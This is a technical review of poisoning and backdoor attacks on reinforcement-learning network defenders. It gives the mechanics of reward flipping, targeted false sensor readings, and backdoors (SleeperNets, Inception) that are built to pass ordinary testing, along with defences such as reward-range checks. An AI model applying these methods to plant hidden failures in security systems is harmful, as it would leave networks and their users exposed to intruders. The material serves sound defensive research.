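# Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement-Learning Agents That Defend Computer Networks

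## How a learned network defender works and where it can be corrupted

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to prefer the actions that earn the most reward over time. Researchers have trained agents to defend networks by responding when an intruder spreads from machine to machine, for example by isolating an infected machine from its neighbours. A poisoning attack corrupts the data, rewards or environment from which the agent learns, so that the trained agent defends the network badly, either all the time or only in circumstances the attacker has chosen.

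Learned defenders are still experimental. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) reports no known examples in production, where automated response instead relies on playbooks, which are scripts that isolate or reinstall a machine when an alert matches a known signature. An engineer can read a playbook line by line, but a learned defender's rule for choosing actions usually lies in the numerical weights of a neural network, so inspection alone is unlikely to reveal tampering.

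### One small network

*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a network of 32 machines and 48 links. One machine is the critical server, two others can take over its work, and three are already infected at the start. The intruder must infect each machine along its path to the server in turn. The defender has to keep the server safe while leaving as many machines as possible uninfected and connected to it.

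At each step the defender receives a list of 80 zeros and ones, called the state. Thirty-two of them record whether each machine looks infected, and 48 record whether each link is up. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their RL textbook, informally describe the state as whatever information the agent has about its environment. That information can be wrong. Han and colleagues assume a detection system that catches 90% of infections and raises no false alarms, so a machine marked clean may still be infected. In other test environments the defender sees less. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes CAGE-2, a public challenge in which teams train defenders on the CybORG simulator. There the defender has only a partial view and can spend a turn examining a single host closely.

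The defender in the 32-machine network then picks one of 68 actions. It can isolate and patch any of the 32 machines, reconnect any of the 32, choose among three options for moving the critical server, or wait. After the action it receives a reward, a single number that reflects whether the server is compromised, how many machines can reach it, how many are infected, what any migration cost, and whether the action was valid. (Isolating a machine that is already isolated, for instance, is invalid.)

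The designer sets these penalties, and they differ between environments. *Defending the unknown* (Acuto, Maskell and D., 2023) compares training methods in Yawning Titan, a simulator where the defender loses 10 points for isolating a machine and 1 for restoring an infected one, and gains or loses 100 for winning or losing the whole game. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024) describes the first CAGE challenge, where the defender loses 0.1 points per turn for each ordinary host on which the intruder has administrator access and 1 for each such server. It also loses 1 for each restoration and 10 when the intruder disrupts the operational server. An agent trained under one scoring scheme will accept sacrifices that an agent trained under another would avoid.

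### How the agent learns

The rule that maps each state to an action is the policy, and training consists of improving it. A reward scores only one step, whereas isolating a busy machine hurts at once and pays off later. RL therefore works with the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In an invented example, isolating a machine brings rewards of −1, +1 and +1 over three steps, because the network loses a machine and then stays safe. Waiting brings +1, +1 and −5, because the infection reaches the server on the third step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.71 for isolation and 1 + 0.9 − 4.05 = −2.15 for waiting, so the agent isolates the machine. With γ = 0.1, the totals are −0.89 for isolation and 1.05 for waiting, so the agent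 waits and the infection reaches the server.

These totals are, in effect, Q-values. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, defines the Q-value of an action in a given state as the return to expect from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values needs only to pick the action with the highest one. To estimate them, it stores each step as a record of four items: the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. It then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

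r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Two of the ingredients, r and s′, come from outside the agent. If either is false the estimate moves the wrong way, and the error travels further, because the estimates for earlier states rest on the estimates for later ones.

Han and colleagues trained two kinds of agent. The Double Deep Q-Network (DDQN) agent learns Q-values with a neural network. The Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C) agent adjusts its policy directly, according to how much better or worse an action turned out than the agent's estimate for that state. Without tampering, both kept the server safe. Each isolated four machines, but only two of these were the same. The DDQN agent preserved 21 machines and the A3C agent preserved 20. Two sound defenders can thus disagree about half of their isolations, so one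 odd-looking choice is poor evidence that anyone has corrupted a defender.

### How software carries out the actions

Software-defined networking (SDN) lets a program act on these choices. In a conventional network each switch has its own control unit, which makes reconfiguration slow. SDN separates the control plane, which decides how devices should handle packets and adjusts their forwarding tables to match, from the forwarding plane, which passes on, drops or changes packets as instructed (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015, *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)*). In the simplest design one central program, the controller, has a view of the entire network and accepts commands from other programs. Han and colleagues' agent read and changed the state of the network through an open-source controller, OpenDaylight. With such a controller, an agent can isolate a machine by telling nearby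 switches to drop its packets and reconnect it by withdrawing that instruction, and a bad decision takes effect as quickly as a good one.

### How a defender can be wrong

A defender of this kind can harm the network it protects in four ways:

- It leaves an infected machine connected, by waiting or by spending its one action somewhere else.
- It isolates a healthy machine, so that users lose a service for no gain.
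- It reconnects a machine that is still infected.
- It moves a service or traffic towards the intruder, for instance by migrating the critical server to a machine that the intruder holds or is about to reach. "Misrouting" here means this error and no other.

Some of these errors can arise from the reward alone. Yawning Titan gives 5 points for a reconnection that reduces the number of isolated machines, and Acuto and colleagues mention no condition that the machine be clean. Only the later penalty for the renewed infection would teach the agent not to reconnect infected machines.

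The simulator also limits which errors an experiment can show. The 145 actions in CAGE-2 cover monitoring, examining hosts, setting decoys, removing the intruder, restoring machines and doing nothing. None isolates a machine or migrates a server. A corrupted CAGE-2 defender can ignore an infected host, or lose one point by restoring a healthy one, but it cannot misroute anything. CAGE-2 results therefore apply to misrouting only by analogy.

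### Three kinds of attack

In general poisoning, someone corrupts the training so that the defender performs worse overall. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the equivalent attack on other machine-learning systems availability poisoning, and notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals it because the loss is large. Monitoring may be less reliable for a network defender. Han and colleagues expect theirs to keep training while in use, and if the readings that feed the training are false, a score computed from them may be false too. They also call poisoning "targeted" when it steers the agent away from particular good actions. That is still general poisoning in the sense used here, because the damage does not depend on a signal.

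A backdoor does wait for one. The poisoner picks a trigger, meaning a signal in the agent's observations, and a target action for the agent to take whenever the trigger appears. For a network defender the target action might be to wait, which leaves an infected machine connected. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, give the poisoner two aims in mathematical form. Write s for an ordinary state, δ(s) for the same state with the trigger added, a⁺ for the target action, π for an honestly trained policy and π⁺ for the poisoned one. Where the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, the poisoner wants

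- π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)), the probability of the target action when the trigger is present, as close to 1 as possible;
- |V(π⁺, s) − V(π, s)|, the gap between the returns of the two policies in ordinary states, as close to 0 as possible.

A poisoned defender that meets the second aim scores about as well as a clean one, so ordinary testing does not expose it. The poisoning rate β, the share of training steps in which the trigger appears, measures how much tampering the attack requires, and a lower β is harder to notice. Rathbun and colleagues also require that triggered states never coincide with ordinary ones. In the 32-machine network, where the state is 80 zeros and ones, a trigger would have to be a combination of readings that normal operation does not produce.

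Deception does not change the defender's training or weights. One form falsifies what a finished defender observes, which NIST classes as evasion. In another, the intruder behaves in ways that the defender never encountered in training. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to devise intruder strategies, had a second model turn them into programs, and ran these against defenders in two simulators. The defenders did far worse than against the usual scripted intruder, although nobody had poisoned them. A backdoor and a deception can look alike from the network's side, since in both cases a defender with good scores suddenly fails, but only a backdoor requires someone to have planted the weakness. Evidence that one attack works is therefore not evidence that the other does. Checking suppliers can help against a planted weakness but not against one left by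 honest training.

### What the attacker knows, and who the attacker is

Security researchers also sort attacks by how much the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study this case to learn how bad the worst outcome could be. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, though they may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. In the 32-machine experiments, the white-box poisoner can consult the model during training, while the black-box poisoner trains a surrogate model, plans the attack on it, and relies on the plan also working against the real model.

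An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it, and the label "black-box" can make an attack sound easier than it is. Han and colleagues' black-box attacker cannot see the defender's model, but can still falsify readings in its training data and is assumed to know the whole layout of the network. Rathbun and colleagues consider the opposite case, an attacker who wrote the simulator and so controls everything that happens in it, but does not know what task the victim will train on.

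The poisoner and the intruder can be different people. Han and colleagues assume one attacker is both, which is natural when the defender keeps learning from the network under attack. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, the poisoner is a software developer who may never have access to the victim's machines. *PNAct* (2025), a paper on backdoors in RL systems that must respect safety limits, describes a user who receives the backdoor from a supplier by outsourcing the training or downloading a finished policy. To use such a backdoor, an intruder must know the trigger and be able to make it appear in the defender's observations, but needs no skill in machine learning. Guarding the network's own sensors will not stop a dishonest supplier, so suppliers need vetting too. Vetting is not enough if the defender is still learning, because an intruder can feed it false readings.

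### Points of entry

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) traces an RL agent from the public code and models it builds on, through software components, the training run and packaging, to its deployment. It defines the point of infection as the earliest stage an attacker compromises, even if the damage shows only later. Five points of entry matter for a network defender.

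The defender gets its state from sensor readings. If the readings are false during training, it learns the wrong behavior. Once it is in use, any trigger or deception has to reach it through those readings.

The reward often depends on the sensors. In the 32-machine network, it is based on the number of infected machines, so a false reading can change both the state and the reward.

The simulator determines what follows from each action. Network defenders depend heavily on simulators because nobody can train an agent against live intrusions on a production network, as Rice and colleagues point out. A dishonest developer's power over training depends on the simulator's design. Two common robotics simulators, MuJoCo and PyBullet, return only states, and the user computes the reward separately, where the developer can't change it. The simulator behind the CAGE 4 challenge itself deducts a point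 from the defenders' reward for each restoration they order. A dishonest developer of such a simulator could tamper with rewards as well as events.

The training library contains the shared code that stores experience and updates the policy. Vyas and colleagues argue that users seldom inspect these components because even small edits can spoil training. A corrupted library also outlasts the model, because retraining a defender with that library runs the same code again.

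The trained defender is saved as a file of weights. Someone who alters that file, or uploads a changed copy under a similar name, needs no access to training.

Vyas and colleagues compare seven backdoor attacks. Five enter during training, which usually requires deep access to the victim's systems. The researchers developed the other two, which enter through a library component and through stored weights. They cite real incidents, including a malicious Python package named torchtriton, as evidence that attackers do reach widely used software through its suppliers. Those incidents involved general-purpose software, and they cite none that targeted an RL agent.

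## Experiments that falsified a network defender's training data

Most of the direct evidence that poisoning can ruin a learned network defender comes from one group, at the University of Melbourne and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. In 2018, Han and colleagues tampered with the training of DDQN and A3C agents guarding a 32-machine network. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, De Vel and colleagues, 2019, revised 2020) used a network three times the size and gave the attacker only a partial map of it. The attacker plants no trigger in either study, so both are evidence about general poisoning, not backdoors.

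Both networks were emulated in Mininet, a program that simulates hosts and switches on ordinary servers. The controller was real software, but the machines carried no users' traffic. In 2018 the team repeated each set of attack experiments 15 to 25 times and sorted the runs by whether the attack had no effect, the defender preserved fewer machines, or the defender lost the critical server.

### Flipping rewards

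The simpler attack falsifies the reward. A DDQN agent learns by shrinking its loss, which is the squared gap between its current estimate and the value that an experience points to:

(r + γ · Q(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a))²

Here a\* is the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. In each batch of stored experiences, the attacker picks the one whose reward most affects the loss and reverses the sign of that reward. In an invented example, the agent estimates an action's value at 1.0, receives a reward of 0.5, and estimates the discounted future reward at 0.3. The gap is 0.5 + 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.2, and the loss is its square, 0.04. If the attacker changes the reward to −0.5, the gap becomes −1.2 and the loss 1.44.

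Han and colleagues let the attacker flip the sign of 5% of all rewards, between one and five in each round of training. The loss rose, as the attacker intended, and learning took longer, sometimes much longer, but the agent still learned the best actions. This may be because the flips left the ranking of the actions unchanged. If they fell evenly, an action with a true reward of r would show an average of 0.95r − 0.05r, or 0.9r, so all rewards would shrink in the same proportion.

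Other ways of choosing which rewards to falsify do more harm. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built attacks that corrupt rewards in a small fraction of training steps and require no knowledge of the learning algorithm or how the environment works. Under these attacks, several standard agents, including DQN, the predecessor of DDQN, learned poor policies in control tasks and simulated robotics. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on controlling wireless networks, describes an attacker who flips the reward's sign only when the agent is doing well, which makes good actions look harmful. That attacker does need to know the environment and the algorithm. Neither paper tests a network defender, so it remains open whether a better-aimed attack would succeed where the 5% attack in the 2018 experiment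 failed.

### False readings

The second attack falsifies the defender's observations. After each action, the attacker may make one clean machine appear infected (a false positive) and one infected machine appear clean (a false negative). This changes the experience (s, a, s′, r) to (s, a, s′ + δ, r′), where δ represents the false readings.

The attacker chooses the machines with the help of the defender's own model. Suppose that the agent, on seeing the true state, would next isolate machine 2.2. The attacker marks each clean machine as infected, one at a time, and checks how highly the model would then value isolating 2.2. The false alarm that lowers this value the most is the one to plant. The attacker does the same with the infected machines, marking each as clean. Against DDQN the rule is to find

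δ = argmin Q(s′ + δ, a′),

where a′ is the action that the agent currently thinks best. Against A3C, which has no Q-values, the attacker minimises π(a′ | s′ + δ), the probability that the agent takes a′.

This may lead the agent to take a worse next action. The agent also stores the experience under a state that never occurred, so its estimate for the earlier action is based on false data. The falsification is hard to detect from the reward, which depends partly on the number of infected machines, because one false alarm and one missed infection leave that number unchanged.

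When the attacker could misreport any machine and tamper with every experience, the DDQN agent preserved an average of 3.3 machines instead of 21, and the A3C agent preserved 4.9 instead of 20.

Which machines' readings are falsified matters more than how many. In an appendix to the second study, Han and colleagues compared four attacks on the original 32-machine network. Flipping rewards and picking the two false readings at random both had almost no effect on the agent's final learned actions. A third attack chose false readings to make good actions earn low rewards and bad ones high rewards. It did less harm than the attack on the preferred action, although it required the attacker to already know the right action for each state. On this network, then, training could tolerate occasional sensor errors, but two well-chosen errors per step ruined it.

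### Weaker attackers

Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could not plausibly misreport any machine at any time, so they limited the attacker to a few of the machines that the unrestricted attack had chosen most often. Against DDQN, the attacker could create false alarms only for machines 3.5 and 4.1, and missed infections only for 2.7 and 3.6. These limits weakened the attack, especially the limit on missed infections, but the agents still preserved fewer than half as many machines as they had without an attack.

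Machines 2.7 and 3.6 are two of the three that the intruder holds from the start. The missed infections permitted against A3C were also on two of these three, 2.7 and 1.5. Hiding an infection on a computer the intruder already controls is about the most realistic form of sensor tampering. The false alarms come from machines the intruder doesn't hold, so they would have to arise in some other way.

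Next the team took away the attacker's access to the defender's model, so the attacker had to choose the false readings using surrogate models with a different number of hidden layers. This black-box attack was only slightly weaker than the white-box one. It also worked when the surrogate and the defender used different algorithms. Keeping a defender's model secret therefore offers little protection. But the surrogates learned the same task on the same network, and an attacker who misjudged the defender's goal might do worse.

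An attacker who knew the whole sequence of isolations that an untampered agent would settle on did more damage than the basic attack, especially to DDQN. An attacker restricted to the first three steps of each training episode did less damage, but the attack still worked. The restricted version matters more for judging the threat, because the basic attack has a poisoning rate β of 100%, which few attackers could sustain.

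The team also tried pushing the agent towards a particular wrong action at each step, and found this less effective than driving it away from the right one. A backdoor requires the harder kind of manipulation, because it must make the agent take a chosen action on demand.

### A larger network and a partial map

The 2019 study used a network of 100 machines and 172 links. Without tampering, the best policy isolated five machines and preserved 82. The defender still saw the whole network, through a detection system that caught 90% of infections. The team reports that any detection rate of 75% or more gave similar results. The attacker knew only part of the network, 34 or 51 machines in the revised version, and could infect neighbouring machines only through links it knew about.

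The attacker trained a DDQN surrogate on the visible part of the network and used it against both kinds of defender. As before, the attacker could misreport only certain machines, with four, six or eight available for false alarms and two for missed infections. In each step it could plant either one or two errors of each kind. In the strongest setting, with eight machines available for false alarms and two errors of each kind per step, the defender lost its critical server in almost every run.

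Making more errors per training step did not always do more damage. With six machines available for false alarms, one error of each kind per step was more harmful than two. Han and colleagues attribute this to the number of training steps affected, since an attacker who makes fewer errors per step can spread the same machines over more steps. An attack that is less conspicuous at any one moment can therefore be more harmful.

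The attack repeatedly targets a small group of machines whose false readings hurt training most. An attacker who sees more of the network is more likely to find these machines and also sees more links to spread along. The team planned to work out the smallest set of machines that an attacker must control to cause a given level of damage. Defenders could use that result to decide which sensors to protect first.

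### Two countermeasures

In 2018 the team tried a small correction to the rewards. Whenever an action earned a positive reward and the agent had not picked it at random, they replaced the reward r with

min(1, 1.05r),

an increase of 5%, capped at 1. The reasoning is that when poisoning begins, the agent still mostly chooses well, so an action that it chose deliberately and that earned something is probably a good one. The attack tries to drive the agent away from such actions, and the extra reward pulls it back. Against the white-box attack on DDQN with limited machines, this made training much less vulnerable. Without an attack it caused at most some delay. Han and colleagues called the results preliminary, and in the larger network the method did not work well.

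The replacement, which they call the inversion defence, tries to undo the attacker's choice. If the attacker looks for the false readings that most reduce the value of the best action, the defender can look for the changes that most increase it. For each experience that arrives, the defender

1. finds the action that looks best in the state as received;
2. flips each machine's reading in turn and notes how far the value of that action rises;
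3. reverses the readings that raise it most, and trains on the corrected experience, either alone or together with the original.

The defender doesn't know which machines the attacker can misreport, so it must try all 100. It must also guess how many readings are false. The team tested guesses that were too low, correct and too high against the strongest attack. With the defence, the share of runs in which the defender lost the critical server fell on average from almost 100% to under 30%. When there was no attack, the agent could usually still learn the best policy with the defence in place, and the DDQN agents that didn't learn it preserved one machine fewer.

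The main drawback was that training slowed considerably, because the attacker in these tests had at most ten machines to consider at each step and the defender had a hundred. The team proposed checking only the most important machines, which would again require knowing which ones those are.

The defender takes as its "best action" the one that looks best in the received state, which the attacker may already have falsified, and it measures improvement with the Q-values that the attacker is trying to corrupt. If the poisoning has already changed which action the agent prefers, the correction will favour the wrong action. The method should therefore work better for an agent that learned a sound policy before the poisoning began than for one poisoned from the start of training, but the results don't separate these cases.

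The attacker in these tests also did not know about the defence. This is a serious gap, because the 2018 paper's survey of the field reports that most defences of machine-learning models fail against an attacker who knows of them and adapts. A smaller experiment in the second study shows how this can happen. The agent compressed its observations into fewer numbers so that false readings might lose their effect, using a mapping built from data gathered before the main training. This worked when the attacker planted only random errors during that early phase. When the attacker aimed its errors from the start, it poisoned the mapping as well, and the defence failed.

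### Attempts by others to repeat the attack

*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Security in Software Defined Networks* (Borchjes, Nyirenda and Leenen, 2023) is the nearest thing to an independent repetition. They also used Mininet and a network of 32 machines and 48 links, though with a different controller and layout, and adapted the false-reading attack. They left out reward flipping because Han and colleagues had found it had little effect. Their largest change was to replace the scripted intruder with a second learning agent that could see the entire network.

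One defender was a DDQN agent. The other used NEC2DQN, which relies on a memory of past successes for the first fifth of the game and then switches to a DQN-type neural network. Each defender faced an intruder of the other type. The table gives each defender's wins out of ten games, with and without poisoning.

| Maximum length of game | DDQN, clean | DDQN, poisoned | NEC2DQN, clean | NEC2DQN, poisoned |
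|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 turns | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 50,000 turns | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 500,000 turns | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Borchjes and colleagues conclude that DDQN is the more vulnerable algorithm. The direction of the result agrees with the earlier studies, but ten games is a small sample. If poisoning made no difference, a gap at least as wide as five wins to one would still appear in about one comparison in seven. The two defenders also faced different intruders, which may explain part of the difference between them.

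The paper also has its own problems. In the shortest games, the lengths of all ten poisoned games are identical for the two match-ups, which is unlikely if the runs were separate. The printed version of the attack also lists clean machines as missed infections and infected machines as false alarms, then sets each to the value it already had, so following it literally would change nothing. These may be errors in the write-up, and the code may have been correct, but they make the paper weak confirmation.

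*Investigation of Poisoning Effects and Defensive Measures on Reinforcement Learning-based Intrusion Response* (2025), a student engineering report, studies how poisoning affects the length of intrusions and the agent's performance in another simulator, the Cyber Security Learning Environment. It also proposes a second agent that adjusts the rewards to compensate. Limited computing power ruled out large experiments. None of these studies independently repeats the 100-machine experiment or tests the inversion defence, so the strongest results, 3.3 machines preserved and a server lost in almost every run, still come from one group.

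### How far the set-up resembles a real network

An intruder on the live network can falsify training data only if the defender keeps learning after deployment, as Han and colleagues expect theirs to. An operator can disable this learning, and a poisoner would then need access to the simulator or the stored training data.

A defender that learned while in use would also train under different conditions from those in the experiments, where training ran in episodes that each began from a fixed starting point. A live network doesn't reset after an intruder takes the critical server, and a defender that learned only from real intrusions would see few of them. The attacker would have fewer steps to falsify, but the defender would also have less true experience to outweigh the false data. The experiments can't show whether poisoning would be easier or harder under these conditions.

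The intruder in both studies follows fixed rules. In the small network it infects a machine only if that brings it closer to the network's backbone, lies on the backbone or belongs to the critical server's subnet. The right response to it is a short, fixed sequence of isolations, and the targeted attack depends on knowing that sequence. An intruder not bound by fixed rules would make the defender's task harder even without poisoning. In the longest games of Borchjes and colleagues, the clean NEC2DQN defender lost seven times out of ten, and poisoning can do less further damage to a defender that is already losing.

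Real alerts are noisier than those in the 2018 study, where the attacker causes every false alarm. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which models an intrusion as a series of attack steps, estimates that the alerts in its test network wrongly indicate 3.3% of those steps when simulated users are active and 1.7% when nobody is. Defenders in that simulator watch individual attack steps instead of one sign per machine, so many more of their readings can be false. Random false readings hardly mattered in the 32-machine network, but that may not hold for defenders of this kind.

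Readings can also be missing. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), a trial on a realistic test network, blocking a machine also stopped its monitoring software from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see what happened there. A state made of zeros and ones has no value for "unknown". *SoK*, by McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), describes the problem more broadly in a review of 66 papers that apply RL to security, including the 2018 study. Intruders have things that no sensor reports, such as stolen credentials, and an agent that treats its observations as the complete state can fail without warning. The review looked for 11 methodological flaws and found an average of 5.8 per paper. The average doesn't show which flaws the 2018 study has, but its team listed full observability and binary states among the things to change.

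The assumption that an intruder can alter readings at all is the easiest to defend. *PocketAgents* (2026), which describes a library of AI agents for network defence, points out that an attacker can set off alerts and shape the recorded evidence through ordinary attack behaviour, without breaking into a sensor. This behaviour could plausibly produce the false alarms on machines that the intruder doesn't control. It is much harder to produce the right false alarm at every step of training, timed to the defender's current preferences. Of Han and colleagues' tests, only the first-three-steps experiment requires substantially less.

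Limiting what a defender can do would contain some of the harm. The software in *PocketAgents* carries out only actions on an approved list, whatever the agent concludes, although false evidence can still change which machine looks suspicious. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that adding a check before disruptive actions can't make a defender wrongly take them more often under normal conditions. The proof doesn't cover the worst case, in which someone has manipulated the readings or poisoned the training. Such a check also doesn't help against a defender that has learned to wait while the infection spreads.

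## Why a hidden failure can be the best policy to learn: the proofs

False readings made Han and colleagues' defenders worse at their job, and the damage showed in the number of surviving machines. A backdoor has to leave ordinary performance alone and still make the defender fail when a trigger appears. RL steers an agent away from actions that lower its reward, so the poisoner changes the problem that the agent learns to solve. The harmful action now earns the most reward whenever the trigger is present, and everything else stays as it was. An agent that solves the changed problem perfectly has the backdoor, so longer training on that problem will not remove it.

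### The altered learning problem

RL theory describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a discount factor γ and a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The poisoner turns the honest task M into M′, which adds a copy δ(s) of every state s. The copy is the same situation with the trigger added to what the agent observes.

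The poisoning rate β sets how often the agent lands in a copy. Where M would lead to s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), M′ leads

- to s′ with probability (1 − β) · T(s, a, s′);
- to δ(s′) with probability β · T(s, a, s′).

The two probabilities add up to the original one, so the trigger itself changes what the agent sees but not what happens to the network. In a training run of 5 million steps with β = 1%, about 50,000 steps would carry the trigger. Rewards for moving between ordinary states stay the same. The poisoner may change rewards, outcomes or both around triggered states, and the published attacks differ mainly in which they change.

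*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) defines the poisoner's two aims as averages over all ordinary states. Attack success is the average of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)), the poisoned policy's probability of taking the target action when the trigger is present. Stealth is measured by the average of |V_M(π⁺, s) − V_M(π, s)|, the gap between the poisoned and honest policies' returns in M, and a smaller gap means greater stealth. Attack success counts every state equally, including those where the target action is disastrous, so a backdoor that works only where doing nothing is harmless gets a low score. Stealth depends only on returns, so a poisoned defender that isolates different machines than an honest one would, but gets the same returns, is perfectly stealthy by this definition.

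### A defender with one decision

The same paper uses a very small task to show why a backdoor is hard to plant, and the task translates easily to a network. Suppose that a defender has one decision to make. If it isolates an infected machine, the network survives and earns a reward of 1 on every later step. If it does nothing, the intruder takes the critical server and the game ends with no reward. The decision itself earns nothing either way. With γ = 0.9, isolating is worth

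γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) = 9,

and doing nothing is worth 0. The poisoner needs the defender to do nothing when the trigger is present.

The obvious method is to give a reward of c for doing nothing and a penalty of c for anything else. TrojDRL, a backdoor attack from 2019, works this way. With the trigger present, doing nothing is worth c and isolating is worth 9 − c, so the method succeeds only if c is greater than 4.5. The threshold depends on the task, so no single value of c works everywhere. At γ = 0.99, for example, isolating is worth 99 before the penalty, and c must exceed 49.5.

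Unpoisoned rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1, and many RL programs clip rewards to a fixed range before the agent learns from them. If the poisoner must also stay between 0 and 1, it can at most give a reward of 1 for doing nothing and 0 for isolating. Doing nothing is then worth 1 and isolating is worth 9, so the defender isolates the machine. TrojDRL can also force the agent to take the target action on some triggered steps, which makes the agent try the action more often but leaves its value at 1.

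The poisoner can win within the range by crediting one action with the result of the other. Suppose the defender does nothing, but the task continues as if it had isolated the machine. Doing nothing is then worth 10, which is the 9 that follows from isolation plus a bonus of 1. Isolating the machine is worth 9, so the defender does nothing.

Fixed poisoning rewards can also spoil a defender's behaviour when there is no trigger. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) gives the example of an agent that can reach its goal by a fast route or by a slow one with an extra state on the way. Every state has a probability β of carrying the trigger, and a poisoned agent receives a reward of c each time it does. The extra state adds an expected γ²βc. If the goal is also worth c, the delay reduces its discounted value by γ²c − γ³c. The slow route is better whenever γ is greater than 1 − β. A network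 defender trained with such rewards could learn to drag out an incident, and someone might notice that.

### SleeperNets: cancelling the future

A fixed payment fails because the value of isolating a machine varies from state to state. The SleeperNets attack adapts the payment to the state. In a triggered state, the agent receives

- 1 − γV(s′) if it takes the target action;
- −γV(s′) if it takes any other action,

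where V(s′) is the return to expect from the next state onwards under the agent's current policy. The agent goes on to collect that same return, discounted by γ, so the two amounts cancel. Only the 1 or the 0 remains. In the one-decision task, isolating brings a reward of −9 and then a future worth 9, which makes 0. Doing nothing brings 1 and no future, which makes 1.

The poisoner must also correct the reward at the step before the trigger. The triggered decision is now worth only 1 to a defender that does nothing, while the ordinary decision is worth 9. Without a correction, any state that leads to the triggered decision would look worse than it is, and the defender's ordinary behaviour could change. The poisoner therefore adds γ · (9 − 1) = 7.2 to the preceding reward. The preceding step then yields 7.2 + 0.9 · 1 = 8.1, the same as without the trigger.

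Rathbun and colleagues use these two adjustments to prove two theorems. The first, on attack success, is that a policy is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there. Once the future terms cancel, the value of a triggered state equals the probability that the policy takes the target action, because that action contributes 1 and every other action contributes 0. The value therefore reaches its maximum of 1 only when the policy always takes the target action.

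The stealth theorem is that a policy is optimal in the ordinary states of M′ if and only if it is optimal in M. After the correction, a policy's values in ordinary states satisfy the same equation in both tasks, so the difference between its two values at any ordinary state equals γ times an average of the differences at the states that may follow. The largest difference therefore cannot exceed γ times itself, and since γ is less than 1, it must be zero. Every policy has the same value in both tasks when no trigger is present, so the same policies are optimal.

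The altered rewards depend on V, which changes as the agent learns. But the cancellation holds for every policy, so at each stage of training the target action is worth exactly 1 more than any alternative. The poisoner has to know V to set these rewards, and in practice estimates it by adding up the discounted rewards that followed in the recorded episode. SleeperNets therefore edits the agent's records after an episode has finished and before the agent learns from them.

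### A check on the range of rewards

In a task whose honest rewards run from 0 to 1, rewards of −9 and 7.2 stand out. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that SleeperNets' rewards can grow without limit and that a victim could look for outliers. In the inception paper, Rathbun and colleagues turn this into a rule that treats any reward outside the honest task's range as tampering. In the one-decision task, this rule catches both SleeperNets and the fixed-reward attack, and it never flags an honest reward. Clipping rewards to the honest range also stops both attacks, even if nobody looks for them. It changes SleeperNets' rewards to 1 and 0, so the defender again compares 1 with 9.

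The poisoner can use smaller rewards by cancelling only part of the future reward, but this weakens the attack. If SleeperNets cancels half of the future reward and adds a fixed reward of plus or minus 1, isolating is worth −1 − 4.5 + 9 = 3.5, more than the 1 for doing nothing.

The rule is less useful when unpoisoned rewards span a wide range. In Yawning Titan, the result of a game changes the score by 100 points, so a poisoned reward of −9 would pass the check. Many of SleeperNets' poisoned rewards could also fall between −100 and 100, since much of the return comes from one large reward at the end. A better rule for such a task would set a separate range for each kind of step.

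### Inception: a good outcome under the wrong name

The inception attack keeps rewards between L and U, the lowest and highest honest rewards. In its version of M′, an agent that takes the target action in a triggered state moves on as if it had taken the best action available. The poisoner also adds a small bonus for the target action and a small penalty for others. If r̂ is the reward on the previous step, the bonus is at most (r̂ − L)/γ and the penalty at most (U − r̂)/γ, and neither may push the current reward below L or above U. These limits exist because the poisoner has to offset each bonus or penalty by changing the previous reward, as SleeperNets does. For example, a bonus of (r̂ − L)/γ requires a deduction of r̂ − L, which brings the previous reward down to exactly L.

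Rathbun and colleagues prove that, for any policy, the target action is at least as good as every other action in every triggered state. This holds because the target action is worth as much as the best ordinary action plus the bonus, any other action is worth its usual amount minus the penalty, and neither the bonus nor the penalty can be negative.

The target action can tie with another, however. If the previous and current rewards are both at the top of the range, or both at the bottom, the poisoner has no room to add a bonus or a penalty. In the one-decision task, the result of 10 against 9 assumes a full bonus of 1. If the defender had earned 0 on the step before, it would value both actions at 9. Q-Incept, the practical version of the attack, avoids such ties by always setting the reward to U for the target action and L for the others. It then corrects the previous reward only as far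 as the range allows, so it loses some of the proof's exactness.

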